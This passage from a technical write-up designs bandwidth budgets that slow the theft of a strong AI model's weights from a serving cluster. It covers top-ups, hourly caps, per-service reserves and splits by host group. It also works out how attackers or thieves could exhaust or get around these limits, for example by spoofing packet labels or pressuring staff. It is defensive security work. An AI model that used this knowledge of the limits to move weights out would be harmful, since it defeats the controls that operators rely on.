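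Approved top-ups are a compromise in which two people confirm that the demand is real and release a fixed extra amount. The 24-hour wait recommended earlier for raising a limit is too long for a busy afternoon, so top-ups have to fit under an existing maximum. The cluster could run on 80 GB a day, with up to 20 GB more available on approval and a 10 Mbit/s link as the final limit. If staff may approve at most k top-ups of size A in a month, no more than 30 × 80 GB + k × A can leave in that month, or 2.5 TB with five top-ups of 20 GB. Customers should need a top-up only about once in 19 months, so a second request within a week would itself be suspicious. If staff start approving top-ups without checking them, the budget is effectively 100 GB a day.

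Some customers could also switch to a weaker model outside the boundary when the budget runs out. Rinberg and colleagues already include such a model in their layered design, where it writes the full text of answers. Its answers wouldn't cross the boundary, so they wouldn't use any of the strong model's allowance. Customers would get worse answers until the next period but would rarely get none.

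### Attackers who use up the budget on purpose

Any hard budget gives an attacker a way to stop the service. One hostile host can leave all the others waiting, and over a 10 Gbit/s link it needs only 80 seconds to use up 100 GB. An attacker with enough accounts could also do this without breaking in, by requesting millions of long answers. About 6.7 million answers of a thousand words would fill the cluster's 40 GB of headroom. The outage also puts pressure on staff to raise the limit, which is what a thief would want.

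Limits over shorter periods slow the theft. If no more than 10 GB may leave in any hour, a thief needs more than nine hours to use up the day's budget. Normal traffic averages only 2.5 GB an hour, so it fits within this limit. With a cap of 10 Mbit/s on each host, a thief using one host would need 22 hours to use up the same budget.

The defender can also reserve part of the budget for each service and keep a common pool for any service that needs more. The shares below are one possible split for the cluster.

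| Service | Reserved per day | Most it can use with the common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | 70 GB | 90 GB |
| Logs and measurements | 5 GB | 25 GB |
| Remote administration and security alarms | 5 GB | 25 GB |
| Common pool | 20 GB | |

An attacker who takes over the logging service can use up that service's 5 GB and the common pool, but customers still have 70 GB, which is enough on 13 days out of 14. The shares also slow a theft through that service, since 2 TB at 25 GB a day takes 80 days. Even a small reserve for administration and alarms is important, because without it an attacker who exhausts the budget might also cut off staff responding from outside.

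The defender can divide the 70 GB for answers further, for example into 7 GB for each of the ten groups of hosts that hold a copy of the weights. An attacker who controls one group can then use at most 27 GB, and the other nine groups keep 63 GB for customers, who need about 54 GB on average. Limits on each customer account restrict hostile customers in the same way, as long as they can't open thousands of accounts cheaply. The limiter should identify services by switch port, because a compromised logging host could label its packets as answers.

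Reservations also reduce the benefit of sharing one total. If the logging service sends only 1 GB of its 5 GB share, the other 4 GB goes unused even if customers are waiting, so it makes sense to reserve only what each service ordinarily needs and leave the rest in the pool. An attacker who controls all the services can still use up the whole 100 GB, leaving customers without service until staff isolate the compromised hosts and release a new allowance.
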